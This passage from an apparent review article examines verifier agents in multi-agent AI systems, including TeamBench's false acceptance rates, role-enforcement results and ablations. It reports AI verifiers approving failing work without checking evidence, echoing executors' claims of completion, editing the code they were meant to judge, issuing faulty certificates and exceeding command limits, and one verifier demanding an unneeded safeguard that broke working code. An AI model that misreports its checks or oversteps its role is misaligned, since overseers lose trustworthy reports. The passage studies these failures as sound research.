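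The false rejection rate therefore fell from 33% to 19%. But if a verifier approves more runs and the same share of its approvals is wrong, it also approves more wrong runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs are complete, which is close to StructAgent's success rate with this model:

| | Screenshots only | Structured evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs approved, of 60 | 40 | 49 |
| Incomplete runs approved, of 40 | 15 | 19 |
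| Approvals that are right | 73% | 72% |
| False acceptance rate | about 37% | about 48% |

The assumption of 60 complete runs affects the exact false acceptance rates but not the direction of the difference between them. Recognising more finished tasks is still useful because it spares the agent needless corrections.

The researchers then reviewed 100 mid-run cases in which the two verifiers disagreed. The structured verifier was right in 63, the screenshot verifier in 31, and six were unclear. The structured verifier was usually right because it could read files, command output, web addresses or application data that the screen did not show reliably. When it was wrong, it had often read outdated data or matched something that only resembled the required result.

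Wu and colleagues suggest using screenshots as a cross-check as well as a fallback. The current system can't do this when a check gives a definite answer, because that answer always overrides the screenshot. Running another check when the two conflict would require an extra call, but it could catch some of those 31 errors.

A better screenshot verifier might also have narrowed the gap. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents one for web tasks that first writes a list of criteria from the request alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so that it doesn't miss evidence from the middle of a long run. It also scores the run with and without the screenshots, to expose claims the screenshots don't support.

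The verifier's false acceptance rate, measured against human judgements, was between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier screenshot judges. Rosset and colleagues credit the design, although their verifier also used a newer model than either judge. The result does not carry over to everything on a desktop, because a screenshot of a spreadsheet can show the right total whether the cell contains a formula or a typed-in number.

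### The right file with the wrong content

Reading the saved file solves that problem, but the verifier still has to know what the file should contain. StateAct tests how well a verifier works without that knowledge. Its main agent works mostly through code, and when it declares a task finished, a separate model called the finish gate inspects the saved result. The gate can read files and application data but can't edit them. It is given only the original request, not the agent's reasoning, plan or report, and it can send the work back up to three times.

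In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the gate found only eight in the calendar's own data and rejected the result. A verifier that accepted the downloaded file as evidence would have missed the error.

The gate did much worse with wrong values. Yang and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks. In its final verdicts, the gate approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it (89%) and rejected only one of the 29 fully correct results. As with VeriMAP's rates, the 89% excludes errors that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection.

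The researchers counted only 14 wrong approvals that a check on the result's structure could have caught. Most of the rest came from wrong values or reasoning. The gate did not use the agent's account, so that account could not have caused the wrong approvals. Instead, the gate used the same sources as the agent, interpreted them in the same way and reached the same wrong answer. In the conference spreadsheet, this kind of verifier would detect an empty cell but could easily accept the wrong city if it and the executor both misread the same web page.

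The gate still seems to have helped. Without it, the share of fully correct results fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks. That could be chance, but six of the 28 tasks the gate sent back ended in full success.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that checks written for a particular application or task judge values better than their general gate, but someone has to build them. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes agents that write such checks in advance. They list what a program can inspect in each application, such as its content, settings and history, and choose a way to read each item. A check might read a browser's state from its debugging interface, for instance, and an application's settings from a database. On a user's own spreadsheet, though, the correct value is usually what the user wanted the agent to find.

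### What the audit of 83 failures found

Wu and colleagues examined 83 runs in which StructAgent with Qwen3.5-27B scored zero, and assigned each failure to one main role.

| Main source of the failure | Share of 83 runs |
|---|---|
| Executor | 33% |
| Planner | 30% |
| Verifier | 30% |
| Environment, such as a blocked website | 7% |

The most common type of failure was wrong verification of the state. In these cases, the verifier accepted weak evidence, failed to recognise a finished requirement, or did not notice that a later action had undone an earlier result.

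The last of these is the problem StateGuard addresses by recording dependencies. StructAgent's requirements also list which others they depend on, and a verifier can mark an old result as invalidated, but only after looking at that result again. The paper describes no program that follows these dependencies and reopens whatever a change has affected. If the agent saves a correct spreadsheet and later overwrites it, the requirement can remain marked as verified.

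The 30% probably understates how often the verifier missed an error. If the executor edits the wrong cell and the verifier approves the edit, both have failed, but the audit attributes the failure to only one main role. The audit also included at most 20 failures from each type of task, so tasks that span several programs, where StructAgent did worst, carry less weight than they would in a count of all failures.

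### A phone agent with its parts removed

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, provide the ablations that StructAgent lacks, for an agent that operates Android phones. Five model-based roles plan the task, track the subgoals, observe the phone, decide what to do and turn decisions into tool calls. Ordinary programs add several gates:

- If a tool call fails, a program cancels the remaining calls in that turn.
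- After the agent types text, a program reads the field back and compares it with the intended text.
- If the agent keeps repeating an action on the same screen, a program warns it and can then force a new plan.

At the end, a model-based goal verifier compares every requirement with a fresh view of the phone. It treats typed but unsubmitted text as unfinished, and it can send the task back to the planner up to twice.

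The researchers removed these parts one at a time and ran each version twice on 90 phone-app tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. They also tested three of the versions on short tasks with simple web pages.

| Version | AndroidWorld, 90 tasks | Short web tasks, 62 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Without the goal verifier | 76.1% | not tested |
| Without the text comparison | 78.9% | not tested |
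| One agent with the checks and other aids | 53.3% | 78.2% |
| One agent without them | 41.7% | 50.0% |

Replacing the separate roles with one agent lowered the score on AndroidWorld by 26.1 points. The single agent kept the goal verifier and most of the other checks but lost the division between planning, tracking, deciding and acting, so the drop doesn't measure the value of a separate verifier. Favreau and colleagues suggest that each role works better when its context contains only what it needs.

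Removing the goal verifier lowered the score by 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 3.3. The effect could be zero, but the estimate is close to the 3.8 points that StateAct lost without its gate. Removing any single programmed gate changed the score by less than one point.

The text comparison was reliable but added little, partly because mismatches were rare and the agent seldom corrected them. The log records 387 checks and 14 mismatches, only two of which the agent then corrected by entering the text again.

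Together, the checks and other aids, including a notepad and screenshots, raised the single agent's score by 11.7 points. Each may matter less in the complete system because another part catches the same problem. For example, if the text comparison is missing, the goal verifier may still detect the wrong text.

On the short web tasks, the checks and aids raised the single agent's score by 28 points. Dividing the work among roles then lowered it by eight, although that drop could be due to chance. A task with one screen and a few clicks needs little planning, and each extra role adds another opportunity for misunderstanding. The same may be true of a data analysis that needs a single query.

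The roles did not all need equally strong models. StructAgent scored 79.4% on AndroidWorld with a small model in every role except the one that decides what to do, but 10% when the deciding role was given a small model. The goal verifier uses the same model as the deciding role, so the second change weakened both, and the experiment can't show how strong a verifier has to be.

Favreau and colleagues later revised the system and averaged 98.0% on new versions of all 116 AndroidWorld tasks. One change made the goal verifier treat the agents' statements as claims and accept only evidence from the device. A log entry now proves that an action ran but not what it affected, so the verifier also needs a later view of the list to confirm a deletion. They changed many other things at the same time and did not repeat the ablations, so it is unknown how much the stricter verifier contributed.

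## TeamBench, a test of verifiers under enforced roles

Favreau and colleagues could not isolate the value of their goal verifier, because other checks in the phone agent caught some of the same errors. Kim and colleagues designed TeamBench, a benchmark from May 2026, to measure the roles separately. They removed the planner or the verifier from otherwise similar teams and compared more than a thousand of the verifier's verdicts with those of a programmed grader.

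### Who may read, edit and certify

Each role works in its own container, a sealed environment with only the files and tools that role may use. Each task has a full specification, a short brief and a workspace, which is a folder of code or data that the team has to repair or extend.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | reads | no access | reads |
| Short brief | reads | reads | no access |
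| Workspace | no access | reads and edits | reads |
| Executor's logs | no access | reads and writes | reads |
| Commands and tests | cannot run | can run | cannot run |
| Final certificate | no access | no access | writes |

All three roles can send messages. The executor never sees the specification, so it has to learn the detailed requirements from the planner. The verifier compares the finished work with the specification and writes a certificate with its verdict.

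The verifier can read files but cannot run commands. In the rainfall task, it could open the joined table and notice that station B appears twice, but it could not run a program to compare the row counts. If the executor logs that every test passed, the verifier can't rerun the tests to confirm it. The verifiers in VeriMAP and StructAgent can request programmed checks, so TeamBench tests a more limited kind of verifier.

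The grader runs a series of checks on the finished work. The partial score is the share of checks that the work satisfies, and a submission passes only if it satisfies all of them. Kim and colleagues compare five conditions:

| Condition | Who works on the task | Who reads the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | one agent with all permissions | the agent |
| Restricted | one agent with the executor's permissions | nobody |
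| Full team | planner, executor and verifier | planner and verifier |
| No planner | executor and verifier | verifier |
| No verifier | planner and executor | planner |

### Nearly half of the failing work approved

To test the verifiers, Kim and colleagues assigned three compact models to the three roles in all 27 possible combinations and ran each combination three times on 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a verdict. The verifiers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that the grader failed, a false acceptance rate of 49.4%. They rejected only 20 of the 305 correct submissions, a false rejection rate of 6.6%.

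| Verifier | Verdicts in 675 runs | Failing work approved | Correct work refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77% | 19% |

The best verifier, GPT-5.4 Mini, gave more than half of the verdicts, which lowers the combined rate. The simple average across the three models is 58%.

A verifier's rejection was much more informative than its approval. Overall, 28% of submissions were correct. Among approved submissions this rose only to 43%, whereas 95% of rejections were right. Approval by Gemini-3 Flash meant almost nothing, because it approved 81% of correct work and 77% of failing work.

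The other 942 runs had no verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never finished. If these runs count as rejections of failing work, the false acceptance rate falls to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). That figure is useful to someone who discards all unapproved work, but it doesn't measure the verifiers' judgement. If the missing verdicts count as verifier failures instead, the verifier failed in 66.5% of all runs.

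Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the grader. Kim and colleagues audited 90 tasks and found a solution that the grader accepts for only 58 of them. For the other 32, nobody has shown that correct work would pass. On the 57 tasks that met all the audit's applicable criteria, the false acceptance rate was 38.7%, which is probably the fairer estimate. But the audit had only nine tasks on which it could test whether the grader detects planted faults.

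Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, found a mismatch of this kind in a task that limits the number of operations. The task generator set the limit from 15 to 30, but the grader always used 20. A verifier that correctly applied a limit of 25 could therefore approve work that the grader failed.

Under the strict pass rule, a submission that misses one of ten checks fails just like one that misses all ten, so a verifier that approves either makes one false acceptance.

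### How the verifiers went wrong

Kim and colleagues inspected the 384 false acceptances and described three patterns, but did not report how common each was. Some verifiers, most often Haiku, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini-3 Flash, repeated the executor's claim that the task was complete without checking it against the requirements. A third group tried to edit the code instead of judging it.

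A program could prevent the first by rejecting any certificate that doesn't cite evidence for each requirement. The second is harder to prevent, because models readily adopt a verdict they are given. In another part of the audit, three models judged 285 finished runs. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.74 (1 is perfect) when the prompt included the grader's verdict, and 0.07 when Kim and colleagues removed it. This suggests that the verifier should see the files first, and the executor's claim only after reaching its own verdict, if at all.

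Superficial checking was already common in older systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. Three of the types concern verification: stopping too early (6.2% of failures), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), and checking wrongly (9.1%). Verifiers often tested only something basic, such as whether the code compiled. Adding a check against the task's overall objective raised one system's success by 15.6%, but Cemri and colleagues warn that a verifier can't prevent every failure.

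MAST's percentages are shares of all recorded failures, so they can't be compared with TeamBench's false acceptance rate. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) comes closer to measuring how bad checks affect outcomes. It applied MAST to newer models and found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of that gap comes from the definition, because a run that delivers a wrong answer after a check will usually count as incorrectly verified.

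*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes two related failures in teams whose members hold private information. An agent may treat another agent's agreement as confirmation when neither has checked the facts, or it may detect a problem and carry on anyway. Read-only permissions don't prevent either failure.

### Enforced roles and role descriptions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether permissions work better than prompts. In one version, prompts assigned the roles, but all roles shared the same tools and message history. In the other, each role had its own container and message history. The comparison used 25 tasks and three model families.

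| | Roles in prompts only | Enforced roles |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Verifier's attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the executor did planning | 261 | 416 |
| Share of turns that broke a role's rules | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Tasks passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |

Enforcement reduced the verifier's attempted edits by a factor of 3.6 but did not make the agents keep to their roles overall. The executor planned more often, perhaps because it could no longer see the planner's reasoning. The difference in pass rate was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could miss an effect of several points.

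The two versions differ in permissions and in shared history, so either difference could explain the drop in edits. A third version, with enforced permissions and shared history, should have separated their effects, but it lost 48 of its 150 runs, mostly because one model reached its usage quota. Kim and colleagues treat its result as inconclusive.

The main benefit of enforcement is that the verdict comes from a role that did not produce the work. If a verifier rewrites the code and then approves it, nobody has checked the new version, and pass rates alone would not reveal this.

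Heng's experiments with a newer model, gpt-6-sol, give a clearer example of a rule that needs a program to enforce it. The agents in each team shared a limit of 20 commands on one TeamBench task. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the current count exceeded it in four of five. No team exceeded it when a program refused the 21st command. Dividing the commands in advance, with 14 for the executor and six for the verifier, also kept teams within the limit, and four of those five runs passed every check.

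On a second task, which involved writing tests, all five ordinary teams issued a faulty certificate. When a program accepted a certificate only if the visible check passed on a rerun, two of five teams issued a faulty one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a program should check the certificate as well as the work.

### Details lost between planner and executor

A drawback of separating the roles is that the planner has to pass on what it has read. Kim and colleagues listed the critical terms in the specifications of 15 tasks, such as specific names and values, and searched for them in 792 runs. The planner's messages contained 79% of the terms on average, but the executor's tool calls and their results contained only 24%. Of the terms the planner passed on, the executor used 21% on average and 13% in the median run.

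The true loss is smaller, because an executor can meet a requirement without using its exact words. Still, the drop from 79% to 24% suggests that more detail disappears after the planner's message than before it. VeriMAP avoids some of this loss because a program runs its coded conditions whether or not the executor retains them.

The loss also makes the verifier more important. In TeamBench, only the verifier sees both the full specification and the finished files, so only it can notice that a requirement was lost.

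### Does the team do better without its verifier?

In the main ablation, Gemini-3 Flash filled every role on 155 tasks. Removing the verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points, while removing the planner lowered it by 2.4.

The result is less surprising because Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three verifiers. It rejected 19% of correct work and 23% of failing work. These rates are close to the point in the reliability arithmetic where retries stop helping, so any correct work it spoiled would lower the score.

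Other results from the same benchmark point in different directions. TeamBench's website reports a tie, with an average score of 0.592 for teams with and without a verifier, in a version of the ablation with 147 tasks. The leaderboard covers 90 tasks and more models. These are its pass rates for every model that scored above 15% as a full team:

| Tasks passed (%) | Solo | Restricted | No verifier | Full team |
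|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash Lite | 5.6 | 21.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

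Six of the nine models passed more tasks with a verifier than without one, two passed fewer, and one passed the same number. Most of the differences are small. Opus 4.7 passed four more tasks with a verifier.

The two large gains, for Haiku and Sonnet, are hard to believe. Both models passed about 30% of the tasks when working alone without the specification, but very few when a planner that had read it helped them. Their Solo scores are also far below their Restricted scores, although the only differences are that the Solo agent can read the requirements and has to certify its own work. A procedural fault is a more likely cause of these low scores than bad judgement.

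The same oddity also undermines the paper's conclusion that roles help models with low Solo scores. Kim and colleagues cite Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which scored 16 to 20 points higher as a full team than in Solo. But all three did at least as well in the Restricted condition, where they had neither a specification nor teammates.

Certificates are one known source of such faults. Heng reanalysed runs by six models on 28 tasks and found that the full team passed 35.4% while a single agent with the specification passed 15.9%. Many single agents had omitted the certificate. When Heng counted those runs as passes, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The leaderboard already makes this correction, so its odd scores must have another cause.

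In the same reanalysis, removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points, the opposite of the main ablation's result. The two analyses used different models, tasks and measures. A verifier that gets the last failing check fixed turns a failed task into a pass but raises the partial score only slightly. If it also spoils some work that was far from passing, the pass rate can rise while the mean partial score falls.

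According to the website, teams also make two to three times as many model calls as a single agent, and a comparison with equal computation is still in progress. Some of a verifier's apparent benefit could therefore come from the extra calls.

### Gains on hard tasks, losses on easy ones

The full team averaged 0.5 points higher than the single agent over the 155 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by the single agent's score into five groups of 31. The team outscored the single agent by 15.7 points in the group where the single agent had done worst and by 8.8 points in the next. In each of the other three groups, the team scored between 7 and 10 points lower.

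Two tasks show how this can happen. In one, a project in several programming languages would not build because its parts expected different folder layouts, and only the specification gave the right one. The agent without the specification scored 0.10. The single agent with full access spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. In the team, the planner relayed the right layout, the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the final score was 1.00.

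Kim and colleagues measure the value of teamwork by comparing what the team recovers with what the specification is worth to a single agent:

(team − restricted) / (solo − restricted)

A value of 1 means the team did as well as a single agent with full access. For the build task, the formula gives 0.90 / 0.35, or about 2.6, although the paper reports 2.0.

The other task was to fix a bug in Django. The single agent scored 0.25, and a planner and executor without a verifier scored 0.33. With a verifier, the executor wrote a patch that would have improved the score, but the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard. The executor overcorrected and broke a test that had passed, and the score fell back to 0.25.

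These explanations are plausible, but part of the pattern across the five groups would appear even without teamwork. Suppose an agent works alone on every task twice, and each attempt is equally likely to score 0.2 or 0.8. Tasks that first scored 0.2 and tasks that first scored 0.8 will both average 0.5 the second time, so the first group will gain 30 points and the second will lose 30. Sorting tasks by a noisy score produces this effect, known as regression to the mean.

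TeamBench scores are noisy. In the experiment with 27 combinations, outcomes varied across the three runs for 29% of the combination-task pairs. Sorting the tasks by one Solo run and comparing the team with a second Solo run would show how much of the 15.7 points remains.

The same noise weakens a test of why teams help. Kim and colleagues expected teams to gain most where the specification was most valuable, but found a correlation of −0.45 between the specification's value (Solo minus Restricted) and the team's gain (full team minus Solo). A Solo score that is low by chance reduces the specification's measured value and increases the team's measured gain. Noise alone would therefore make the correlation negative, so the result doesn't rule out their original idea.

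### People approved failing work too

Kim and colleagues ran a small study in which 18 people took the same roles across 40 sessions. In 17 sessions, one person worked with an AI planner and an AI executor and gave the final verdict. These sessions took a median of three minutes and two actions. The participants approved 16 of the 17 results, but only four passed the grader.

In another 11 sessions, three people shared the roles. They took a median of 26 minutes and approved every result. None of the results passed the grader, but many came close, with a median partial score of 0.83. Some of the approved work may have been correct, because the researchers graded it afterwards and could not fully recreate the environment for one of the tests.

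In a survey, only four of 32 responses from these teams named missed verification as a main cause of problems, while 17 named time pressure. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the models' frequent false acceptances. But someone who overlooked an error would not know to report it, and judging by the verdicts, people seem to have been at least as lenient as the models. Replacing the model verifier with a hurried human reviewer would probably not solve the problem of false acceptances.

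### Nine judges, about two votes

A team could ask several models for a verdict, but their errors may overlap. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train models. One of those studies found that nine frontier judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ, the usual formula for the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

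n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of about 0.44 are equivalent to two independent judges. At 0.26, the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families, they would be equivalent to about three.

TeamBench indirectly tests whether it helps to use a verifier from a different company than the executor. Averaging the published pass rates of the 27 model combinations gives 19.3% for teams that used the same model as executor and verifier, and 16.6% for teams that used different ones. Each model filled each role equally often in both groups, so the comparison is balanced. These results show no sign that mixing models helps, though the difference could be chance, and pass rates measure the whole team, not just the verifier.

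The three judges in the audit had the opposite problem because, with the grader's verdict hidden, they agreed little more than chance would predict. Gemini-3 Flash approved 53% of the runs and the other two approved about 10%, while the grader passed 14%. Accurate judges would have agreed, so independence is useful only when each judge is reasonably accurate.

Verifiers can err towards approval or rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a model that checked mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and another in which a model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. They conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the checker tests and who built it. VeriMAP's generated tests also erred towards rejection on the harder programming tasks.

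Better models may not remove the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers that one verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models agree with each other almost completely and rarely correct one another, while smaller ones stay more independent. The TeamBench results don't show whether better models would help, because Kim and colleagues report false acceptance rates only for the three compact models.

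### Little evidence on data analysis

Of TeamBench's 851 task templates, 650 come from bug reports in open-source software and 30 are data-science tasks. The leaderboard includes eight data-science tasks, but Kim and colleagues don't report separate results for them. The 155-task ablation has no data-science tasks, so the 5.5-point and 15.7-point figures were measured on other kinds of work. The ablation does include data pipelines, which were among the three categories where teams scored furthest below a single agent, though each category has only a few tasks.

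The ban on running commands probably matters more for data than for code. A verifier can find some programming errors by reading a short function, but it can't reliably add up a column of 10,000 numbers by reading it. A verifier that could query the data might do much better, but TeamBench did not test one.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study with the same lead author, is more informative about data analysis. It compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using the same tools and a similar amount of computation. None of the teams had a dedicated verifier, but in the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the agents' reports before combining them. In the independent design, the system joined the reports without comparing them.

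The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates from the text of the traces, not rates of wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance after controlling for other factors.

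Teams tended to stop helping when a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks, which resembles the TeamBench pattern. The statistical term behind this threshold was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark. However, the threshold matched the outcome for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs in software repair and command-line work.

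The largest gains came on Finance Agent, a benchmark of entry-level analyst tasks and the closest of the six to data analysis. The single agent succeeded on 34.9% of the tasks and the centralised team on 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. The independent team, which did not compare reports, succeeded on about 55%, a relative gain of 57%. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the research among several agents, and at most about eight of the 28 percentage points came from the orchestrator's checks and coordination.

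Cross-checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% on Finance Agent, where the researchers say that structured numbers made verification easier. The effect varied by type of error. Across the benchmarks, centralised teams cut the rate at which agents omitted necessary information from 16–25% to 8%, but the rate of numerical errors, such as mistakes in rounding or converting units, fell only from 21–24% to 18%. An orchestrator reading a report can often see that a topic is missing, but a wrong number is hard to spot without repeating the calculation.
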